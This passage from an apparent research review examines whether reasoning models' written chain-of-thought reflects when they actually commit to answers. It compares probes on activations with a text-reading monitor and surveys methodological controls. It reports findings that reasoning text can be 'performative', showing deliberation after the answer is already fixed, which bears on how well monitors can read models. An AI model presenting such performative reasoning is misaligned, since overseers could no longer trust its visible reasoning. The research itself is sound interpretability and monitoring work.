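| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy kept (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4 | 100.8 |
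| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1 | 98.2 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the difference almost disappears on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it falls by only about half, so the contrast between recall and multi-step reasoning is much less clear in that model.

A decision can be decodable early even when the difference in slopes is near zero. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, for example, their slopes would be equal. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final answer in about 60% of cases. With two independent random guesses, at least one would match 44% of the time.

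The monitor's instructions also widen the gap, because the monitor is supposed to avoid solving the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe always picks an option and can use anything the activations contain about the question. The gap measures how little the text reveals about the coming answer. It doesn't show that predicting the answer requires the activations, because a strong model that answered the MMLU-Redux questions itself would often predict DeepSeek-R1's answers too.

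### Model size, backtracking and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models, all Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best attention probe averaged 55% accuracy for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that larger models can recall more answers directly, so they need less reasoning for the same question. But the smaller models' training also differed from the original's, and probes performed poorly on most layers of the 14B and 32B models, which may reflect unstable training.

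If a model wrote "wait" or "actually" when its answer was already fixed, the text would clearly be imitating deliberation. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked every step where the text corrected itself, reported a new insight or questioned earlier reasoning. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 marked steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Marked steps are about half as common in the confident responses, which is a weaker result than the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts.

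The timing of reconsiderations is also unclear. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and it changed with the number of steps counted after the shift.

The probe's confidence was accurate enough to use for deciding when to stop the reasoning. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning when the probe reached 95% confidence, and taking the probe's prediction as the answer, cut token use by about two thirds on MMLU-Redux and one third on GPQA-Diamond. The slight gain in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond is probably due to chance, since the benchmark has few questions.

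### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer becomes settled. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond. They cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$, the probability of the answer's first token after sentence $i$. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

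$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

They also set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning, $p_0$, and the confidence after all of it, $p_n$:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

When confidence is below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has an intermediate guess if the forced answer differs from the final one, and its final guess if they match. Suppose confidence is 0.20 before the reasoning and 0.25, 0.22, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after each of its five sentences. The threshold is 0.55, and the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.63.

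Every run has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't show that commitment is sudden. The evidence that it is sudden comes from GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 runs, where the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The paper's main text treats $p_i$ as confidence in any answer, but an appendix treats it as confidence in the final answer. If it is confidence in any answer, the largest rise could mark a guess that the model later drops.

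The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B, depending on the benchmark, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Many runs went through one or more confident intermediate guesses before the boundary. Runs with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without, at 688 tokens against 306 on MATH-500. The wrong guesses also recurred when GPT-OSS-20B tried the same problem again, with a median overlap of 0.71 between the sets of guesses in two runs. This suggests that the model uses the text before the boundary to work out its answer. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so readers can't use them to tell whether the model is still undecided.

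To test the two parts of the reasoning, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 runs by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With 50% of the numbers changed, these rates fell to 27% for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

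The comparison favours the later part, because the model keeps the intact text up to the boundary in one condition and gets no text after the errors in the other. Even with that intact text, corrupting half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model reaches the same answer without the later sentences, but errors in them can still change it.

Forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, so the researchers trained attention probes, using only MATH-500, to recognise the three stages from the activations of recent sentences. On new problems from that benchmark, the probes detected the boundary in 92% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs and 98% of Qwen3-14B's, but in only 62% of Gemma's. On the other three benchmarks, detection ranged from 69% to 99%. The probes seldom found the exact sentence. On MATH-500, they did so in 27% of runs for GPT-OSS-20B, 15% for Gemma and 4% for Qwen3-14B. They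 usually detected the boundary late, with a median delay of 9% to 30% of the reasoning. Because the probes' training labels come from forced answers, any errors in that method also affect the probes.

### Commitment by task

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison between tasks in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. They forced each model to answer before it began reasoning and again after every sentence of its reasoning. The table shows the range across these six settings.

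| Task | Answer never changed (% of queries) | Average number of changes | Reasoning after the last change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99 | 0.02–0.79 | 24–53 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88 | 0.17–0.91 | 16–65 |
| Multiple choice | 50–68 | 2.2–4.3 | 35–47 |
| Numeric answer | 8–31 | 6.8–13.8 | 25–51 |

The last column must leave out queries whose answer never changed, because otherwise all of their reasoning would count. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32% of queries on average. That average depends on the mix of tasks, and it would be much higher without tool choice, where the answer almost never changes. GPT-OSS-20B changed its choice of tool more often than the Qwen3 models did, which is consistent with its lower early agreement in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments.

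Actions in a simulated environment can take longer to settle. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in the reasoning, they forced it to choose one of the four directions. The probability it gave to the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed an average of six times per decision and stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a clear choice, the forced choice nearly always settled before the stated one, by a median of 523 tokens.

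### When an interruption misleads

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a case where forced answers get worse during the reasoning. He gave addition problems with two- and four-digit numbers to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in training and one from the end. They were right 99% and 98% of the time when he asked for the answer at once. When he interrupted them two thirds of the way through a written solution and forced an answer, they were right only 17% to 22% of the time. With the complete solution, they were right 89% to 96% of the time.

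Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation biases the forced answer towards the partial results in the text. The models are unlikely to have lost the ability to add and then regained it. Boppana and colleagues saw a milder version in the 14B and 32B models, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. A changed answer in the middle of a calculation is therefore weak evidence that the decision has changed. This may partly explain why numeric tasks look especially unstable in the results of Datta and colleagues.

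Probes can fail on problems that a model can answer immediately. The models Dalton tested could add correctly without writing any steps, but linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted a digit of the sum with about 23% accuracy on average across layers, and 26% in the best layer. Always choosing the most common digit would have been right 25% of the time. The models may compute each digit only when they are about to write it, so a model that can answer immediately does not necessarily have the answer stored at the end of the prompt.

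*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports the same kind of interruption on school-level word problems. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters did not have the answer early in their reasoning, and the paper concludes that they compute it step by step.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues conclude that task difficulty determines how early a model commits, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every run in which the model was already right without reasoning, and every run in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed most of the easy cases that create the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*. Across the wider range of tasks that Datta and colleagues studied, the task matters more than the model, since every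 model's choice of tool is more stable than any model's numeric answers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, also report that the benchmark matters more than the model. They studied nine open-weight models with the logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion into word probabilities to its earlier layers. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. Internal commitment and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps overall, with averages ranging from 27% on a planning benchmark to 78% on GPQA-Diamond. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, agreement was about 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and 19% for the 14-billion version. Such large differences between similar models suggest that the measure is fragile.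 It also tracks the correct answer, which may not be the one the model eventually gives.

Okcu and colleagues describe commitment as gradual, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a sharp boundary in the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. Averaging over many decisions would make the change look gradual even if each decision changed suddenly at a different point, but it cannot explain the six changes of preference per decision. The tasks differ, and a run can contain both several reversals and one rise in confidence larger than the rest.

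The result also depends on how commitment is defined. If the forced answers after successive sentences are B, B, C, B, B, a definition that allows no later change puts commitment at the fourth sentence, while one that treats a single deviation as noise puts it at the start. When Datta and colleagues ignored such brief deviations, the share of multiple-choice queries with no change rose from 55% to 65% for Qwen3-14B. Dalton's definition is stricter and requires the forced answer to be correct at every later point. By that standard, at most 18.8% of runs on four- and six-digit sums were committed halfway through. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead defines commitment as the point where the model's preference among the possible answers, measured by their probabilities, becomes stable.

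*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises the possibility that a probe applied in the middle of the reasoning reads the candidate the model is about to name rather than the final answer. Late commitment also occurs outside arithmetic. In the *Why2Speak* experiments, the decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning.

All of these studies locate commitment in hindsight, which makes checking look less useful than it is. Suppose a model checks its answer in twenty runs and finds a mistake in one. In the other nineteen runs, the check comes after commitment and seems redundant, while in the run with the mistake it moves commitment later. Using a probe to stop the reasoning early means stopping before it is clear whether a check would find a mistake. This can lower accuracy substantially even when little text is cut. On ZebraLogic, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the boundary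 its probe detected saved 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

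## Ruling out cues in the prompt and overfitted probes

A high probe score can come from cues in the prompt or from overfitting. Overfitting happens when a probe with many weights learns chance patterns in its training runs that don't hold in other runs. The two problems need different controls.

### What the words alone predict

The usual text-only baseline is logistic regression on the prompt's TF-IDF-weighted word counts, trained on the same runs and labels as the probe. TF-IDF multiplies each word's count by a factor such as $\ln(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of prompts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. This gives a word that appears in every prompt a weight of zero and a rare word a large weight.

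Suppose a baseline of this kind predicts tool calls with an AUROC of 0.88, and a probe at the pre-reasoning position reaches 0.91. The probe's score is weaker evidence of an early decision than it looks, because out of 100 pairs of runs, one with a tool call and one without, the baseline ranks 88 correctly from the words alone, and the probe ranks only three more. If the test set has 100 runs of each kind, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance. To check, the researcher can redraw the test runs at random many times, with repeats allowed, and see how often the probe's advantage disappears.

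A clear request can settle the model's decision at once, so the model may already have decided even when the baseline succeeds. But a probe that picked up only the request's topic would do about as well.

The comparison also depends on the baseline, since a weak one makes the probe look better than it is. The prompt fully determines the activations at the pre-reasoning position, so a text classifier powerful enough to imitate the model would match any probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a 2026 paper on probing for safety-related concepts, a baseline using only word patterns detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. For toxicity, its AUROC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500.

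Testing probes on prompts with misleading wording is one way to get past surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes 220 such prompts when testing whether probes can tell what capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with 62% for two text-only baselines, one using short word sequences and the other sentence embeddings.

Another way is to give the baseline every cue the researcher can think of. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the probes predict whether a model will refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these mention a year, which a classifier can easily detect. The study therefore uses four baselines, ranging from word counts to a classifier that also knows each question's subject and expected difficulty.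 The probe was more accurate than the strongest baseline by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the gap was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test sets. On questions about later events alone, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B was 9.6 points, so the year alone does not explain the result.

### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* applies these controls to a decision made with and without written reasoning. An assistant follows a synthetic conversation between several people and must decide whether to speak or stay silent. It might need to correct a false claim, for example, or define a term. Speaking is right at only about 13% of decision points, so the researchers rely on AUROC instead of accuracy.

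The model tested was Qwen3-8B, which can respond with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the points where it should have stayed silent. Reasoning cut this to 23%, but the model then missed 58% of the opportunities to speak, up from 3%.

In the full dataset, the cases that called for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could separate the two sources without detecting any decision. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis within each type of situation, where the wording and structure are more alike. They trained the probe on 70% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and chose the layer using only the training cases. The table gives averages over repeated splits, with standard deviations where the paper lists them.

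| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 ± 0.034 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 ± 0.045 |

Before the reasoning, the probe's advantage over word counts is 0.033, smaller than the variation between splits. A general failure to detect early decisions is unlikely to explain this result, because probing worked on a second version of the model that was trained to decide immediately without reasoning. That version's decision was readable at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts.

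By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written its conclusion, and the activations can encode that text. This is a simpler explanation for the probe's high score at that point than a hidden decision. The baseline uses only the prompt, and one that also used the reasoning text might score nearly as well. The result shows that the decision becomes available during the reasoning, but not that it is available only in the activations.

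A behavioural test suggests that the content of the reasoning has some influence on decisions. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%.

The timing analysis has only 196 cases, and it may have found no early signal because its contexts were only three lines long. On complete conversations, the probes detected a modest signal before the reasoning, and the words did not explain it.

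### Output confidence

A probe may also pick up the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal this accounts for. His probes predict the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. He calculated the correlation between probe scores and loss, then calculated it again after removing what confidence could explain. With a single control $z$, this partial correlation is

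$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, probe scores correlate at 0.5 with loss and 0.6 with the model's uncertainty, and uncertainty correlates at 0.7 with loss. Controlling for uncertainty reduces the correlation between probe scores and loss to 0.14, so most of what the probe predicted was already in the output.

In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations. It fell to 0.211 after Carmichael also controlled for how widely the model spread its probability over other words. Across 14 models from six families, the first two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

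These figures are for loss on ordinary text and may differ for decisions. The equivalent control for a decision is to force the model to answer without reasoning and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If those probabilities predict the eventual answer as well as the probe does, the probe adds no information beyond the model's output.

### A model that always answers "yes"

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used this control on a model that always gave the same answer. The paper's 600 logic problems cover 30 proof structures, each in 20 subject areas. Each problem appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single edit. The model has to say in one word whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so half of its answers were right.

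A linear probe on the same model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on proof structures that were not in the probe's training data. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

Part of the signal came from the conclusion alone, because a false conclusion often sounds less plausible. A probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. When the edit only swapped two roles, which leaves the words the same and both versions plausible, removing the premises lowered the score much more, from 0.915 to 0.592.

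The model's output also contained information about the correct verdict. Subtracting the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. But the model always chose "yes", because the difference was always positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on the other proof structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore visible in the output probabilities. The probe's remaining advantage was 0.076, and only 0.008 in Qwen3-8B.

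The score of 0.964 is evidence that the model knows the right verdict, in the sense that its activations contain the verdict in a form that a linear probe can read. It doesn't show that the probe can read the model's decision, which was "yes" in every run. The AUROC of a probe for that decision would be undefined, since the measure needs both "yes" and "no" decisions. Anyone who used the probe's output to predict the model's answers would have predicted hundreds of "no" answers that the model never gave.

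### Random labels and selectivity

A simple test for overfitting is to assign every run a random label, train the probe as before, and score it on other runs with random labels. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images, probes trained this way scored about 0.48 on average, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Probes trained on real labels scored at least 0.99 on the same kind of activations. In Lee and colleagues' work on hallucinations, probes trained on random labels scored 0.500.

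Chance performance here suggests that no information has leaked from the test runs into training. But it is little evidence about whether the probe memorises. Independent random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new runs, so a probe could fit all of its training labels and still score 0.5.

The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make memorisation visible. They worked with probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label, and this helps on the test set because the same words return there. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

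$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones (the control task), a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of what the activations represent.

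A control task for decisions has to attach random labels to something that recurs across runs. For tool calls, a researcher could randomly assign each tool the label "call" or "no call" and use that label in every run that offers the tool. If a probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, it might only be detecting which tool is offered.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied the activations at each reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether this would produce the right answer. Copying from early tokens succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Their controls therefore used position in the reasoning as the recurring element. One control gave each position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real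 labels among questions at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are AUROCs averaged over 25 tasks. The last column shows that position alone predicts the outcome only slightly better than chance, so the probes mostly relied on other information.

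A probe can have low selectivity because it is good at extracting information from activations. The activations identify each word, so the probe can learn even random labels attached to words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% when parts of speech were assigned to words at random, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective design.

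High selectivity doesn't rule out misleading cues either. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% balanced accuracy, which was almost never reached with shuffled labels. But the three kinds of problem also had different formats, which explained the entire separation.

### Choosing the layer

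Choosing the best layer on the test runs inflates its score, and the effect is larger when there are fewer runs. For a probe that has learned nothing, the AUROC on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative test runs varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 30 runs of each kind and no signal, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.075, so the best of 18 independent layers would have an average AUROC of about 0.64. With 250 runs of each kind, that average would fall to 0.55. The layers of a real model are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller. But the timing analysis in *Why2Speak* had only about 60 test cases per split, and choosing the layer on those cases could have created much of the apparent early signal.

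Nested selection avoids this. The researcher sets the test runs aside, divides the training runs into parts, and compares the layers on those parts alone. The researcher then trains a new probe on the best layer, using all the training runs, and scores it once on the test runs. The same procedure works for choosing the token, penalty or probe design. Nested selection sometimes makes a negligible difference to the score. When Villuri and colleagues chose the layer this way, they picked layer 18 for all 30 held-out proof structures, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.001.

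A comparison with a baseline can also be biased. The refusal results above compare the best of 29 layers for the probe with the best of only four baselines, all selected on the same test data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* acknowledges that this slightly favours the probe, so a margin of a couple of points is weak evidence that the probe is better.

### More inputs than training cases

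A perfect fit to the training runs is not evidence that a probe has found a signal, because a linear probe with $d$ inputs can generally match any labels, even random ones, on up to $d+1$ runs. Perfect fits are common even for probes on a single layer. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier separated the training examples without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

Pooling activations across token positions or layers makes the imbalance worse because it gives the probe more inputs. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses 5,376 inputs, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses 10,752 by joining three token positions of 3,584 numbers each. The probe that reads all layers of Qwen3-4B to predict whether a task needs a tool uses far more inputs than either.

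| Probe | Inputs | Cases | Inputs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the Choice* | 5,376 | 2,625 | 2 |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | 10,752 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Tool need, all layers of Qwen3-4B | 94,720 | 900 | 105 |

A high ratio makes the controls more important, but it does not make a result wrong. The tool-need probe, trained with a penalty on large weights, did well on new tasks. A pooled probe also involves more choices, such as which layers and tokens to include, and nested selection has to cover all of them.

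A probe with many inputs can also score well by memorising training questions if the test set contains near-copies of them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* keeps all variants of a question on the same side of the train-test split. It also compresses the 10,752 inputs to the 128 directions along which they vary most. This limits overfitting but can discard a signal that accounts for little of the variance. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the direction between the average true and false answers accounted for less than 3% of the variance.

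A probe that reads every token of the prompt can also work as a text classifier, since it has access to something close to the words themselves. Its baseline should therefore be just as flexible. A researcher could train the same pooled probe on the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, and report only the improvement over that baseline.

A probe trained on too little data can also miss a signal that is present. One control score in *Before the Choice* rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the number of training cases grew from about 218 to 852. Carmichael found that a probe on Qwen 2.5 0.5B detected almost nothing with fewer than 450 training tokens per input, but gave a normal score with more than 600. Repeated training runs on the smaller amounts of data agreed closely, so checking their consistency would not have revealed the problem.

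### New datasets and problem structures

Random splits put similar prompts in both training and test data. A harder test is to hold out an entire dataset or, as Villuri and colleagues did, a type of problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their probes on all the other tasks, and 587 of 600 combinations scored above chance. But the average score across different types of reasoning was 0.65 for LLaMA and 0.62 for Qwen, well below the scores on the original tasks.

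How well probes transfer can also differ sharply between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes for whether an answer will be correct kept about 81% of their advantage on new datasets for Llama 3.2 3B, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. In *Why2Speak*, a probe trained on the short contexts performed close to chance on complete conversations, but new probes trained on those conversations showed a similar pattern over time. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that the original signal was false, because the model may represent the same decision differently in another setting.

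Even successful transfer does not prove that a probe reads the model's decision, because a misleading cue can transfer too. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and used probes on activations from before the answer to predict whether it would be correct. On new proof structures, a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than every probe.

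The researchers designed a second task without such cues, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model has to verify a proposed final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, and a probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. With the moves included, a probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.704 for paths of two or three steps and 0.581 for longer ones, far lower than on the logic problems.

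### Checklist for a published result

- Does the label record what the model did, or what would have been correct?
- How well do the prompt's words predict the same label, and is the probe's advantage larger than its uncertainty?
- Would a forced answer or the model's output probabilities do just as well?
- Did the researchers choose the layer, tokens and penalty without using the test runs?
- How many inputs does the probe have for each training case, and can it learn a control task?
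- Do all variants of a prompt fall on the same side of the split?
- Does the advantage over the baseline, and not just the score, hold up on new kinds of prompts?

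## Telling a decision from the next word, the correct answer and the option letter

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read something that only coincides with the decision. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the prompt ended with "Answer: (", and the model wrote "B". At the final bracket, B was the next word, the letter of the correct option and the model's decision, so a probe that predicted "B" could have been reading any of them. To separate them, researchers need cases where they differ, such as when the model is about to name an option it will later reject, when it answers wrongly, or when the prompt labels its options in an unusual order.

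### The next word

A model often names several candidates in its reasoning before it settles on one. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer will score well even if the model is still only considering that candidate. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at the same token, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer.

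The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles, such as chains of rules, with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface cue reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B had to write out their reasoning as ordinary text and finish with an answer line. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles, but a probe at the end of the prompt found its answer only 17.8% of the time, which is chance. Llama-3.1-8B solved 51.1% with written reasoning and 17.8% without it.

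The researchers kept only the runs that ended in the correct answer. In each run they looked for the first wrong candidate that the model named before it had named the right one, and read the activations at the token just before that name. The probe compares these activations, $x$, with the model's activations for each candidate's name, $a_k$. It compresses both to four numbers and takes their dot product as the candidate's score:

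$$s_k = (Ux) \cdot (Va_k)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $U$ and $V$, and the candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds $1/K$ of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate at these tokens, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right one would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

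$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{K}\right]\right]$$

Here $M$ is the next name, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over puzzles, which differ in their number of candidates. The table gives accuracies, with chance levels in brackets.

| Model and task | Runs | Next name | Final answer | Emission gap |
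|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the next name exceeds chance by 0.73 and the final answer by only 0.035, a margin that could be luck in a sample of 353. The last row is weaker evidence because it includes tokens from after the model first named the right answer. The researchers added these because only 61 logical deduction runs had a suitable token before that point.

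Han and colleagues then measured the final-answer probe's accuracy around the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before that point, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. This quick rise and fall suggests that the probe was mostly decoding the upcoming word. Someone who read the activations only at the token before the answer might mistake the high accuracy for evidence that the model had been holding a decision.

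The main results come from the last layer, which has to predict the next token, but in Qwen3.5-4B the gap between how well the next name and the final answer can be read also appears at layer 20 of 32. The next name was already readable there with an accuracy of 0.906, while the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

The probe may also have been unable to detect a final answer at these tokens. To check, the researchers added the correct candidate's activations to the model's activations and retrained the probe. Accuracy was 0.975 with the full signal, 0.317 with a tenth of it and 0.249 with about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 when they added nothing. On DecisionDepth, the probe could therefore have picked up a fairly weak signal of this form. The model may represent its answer in some other form, which this control would not reveal. On logical deduction, the probe missed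 even the one-tenth signal, so its low score there is weaker evidence that no answer was present.

An exploratory experiment replaced the activations before one wrong name with those from before a different name in the same run. Qwen3.5-4B then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random token. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This is expected if the activations at that token mainly determine the next word, but the model can also recover from one altered name by going back to the puzzle.

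The same researchers found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B when it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU in its reasoning mode. They used attention probes over all the text so far, like those Boppana and colleagues used to decode early answers. The next-word target was the first option letter mentioned within the next 64 tokens, at positions where that letter differed from the final answer. Across 467 questions, the final-answer probe at layer 22 beat its baseline, which always guessed the most common letter, by 0.628. The next-letter probe beat its own baseline by 0.230, so an upcoming word cannot explain the final-answer probe's score. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any letter, and copying the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 0.175.

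The sizes of the two gains are not directly comparable because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. Even the best single guess for each question would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time.

Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the order, because the model, task, token positions, type of probe and reasoning mode all changed together. To find out, they tested Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the MMLU method. On MMLU, the result for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19. This suggests the reversal did not require a change of model, although they wrote the rules for this analysis after some of its probes had failed their training checks.

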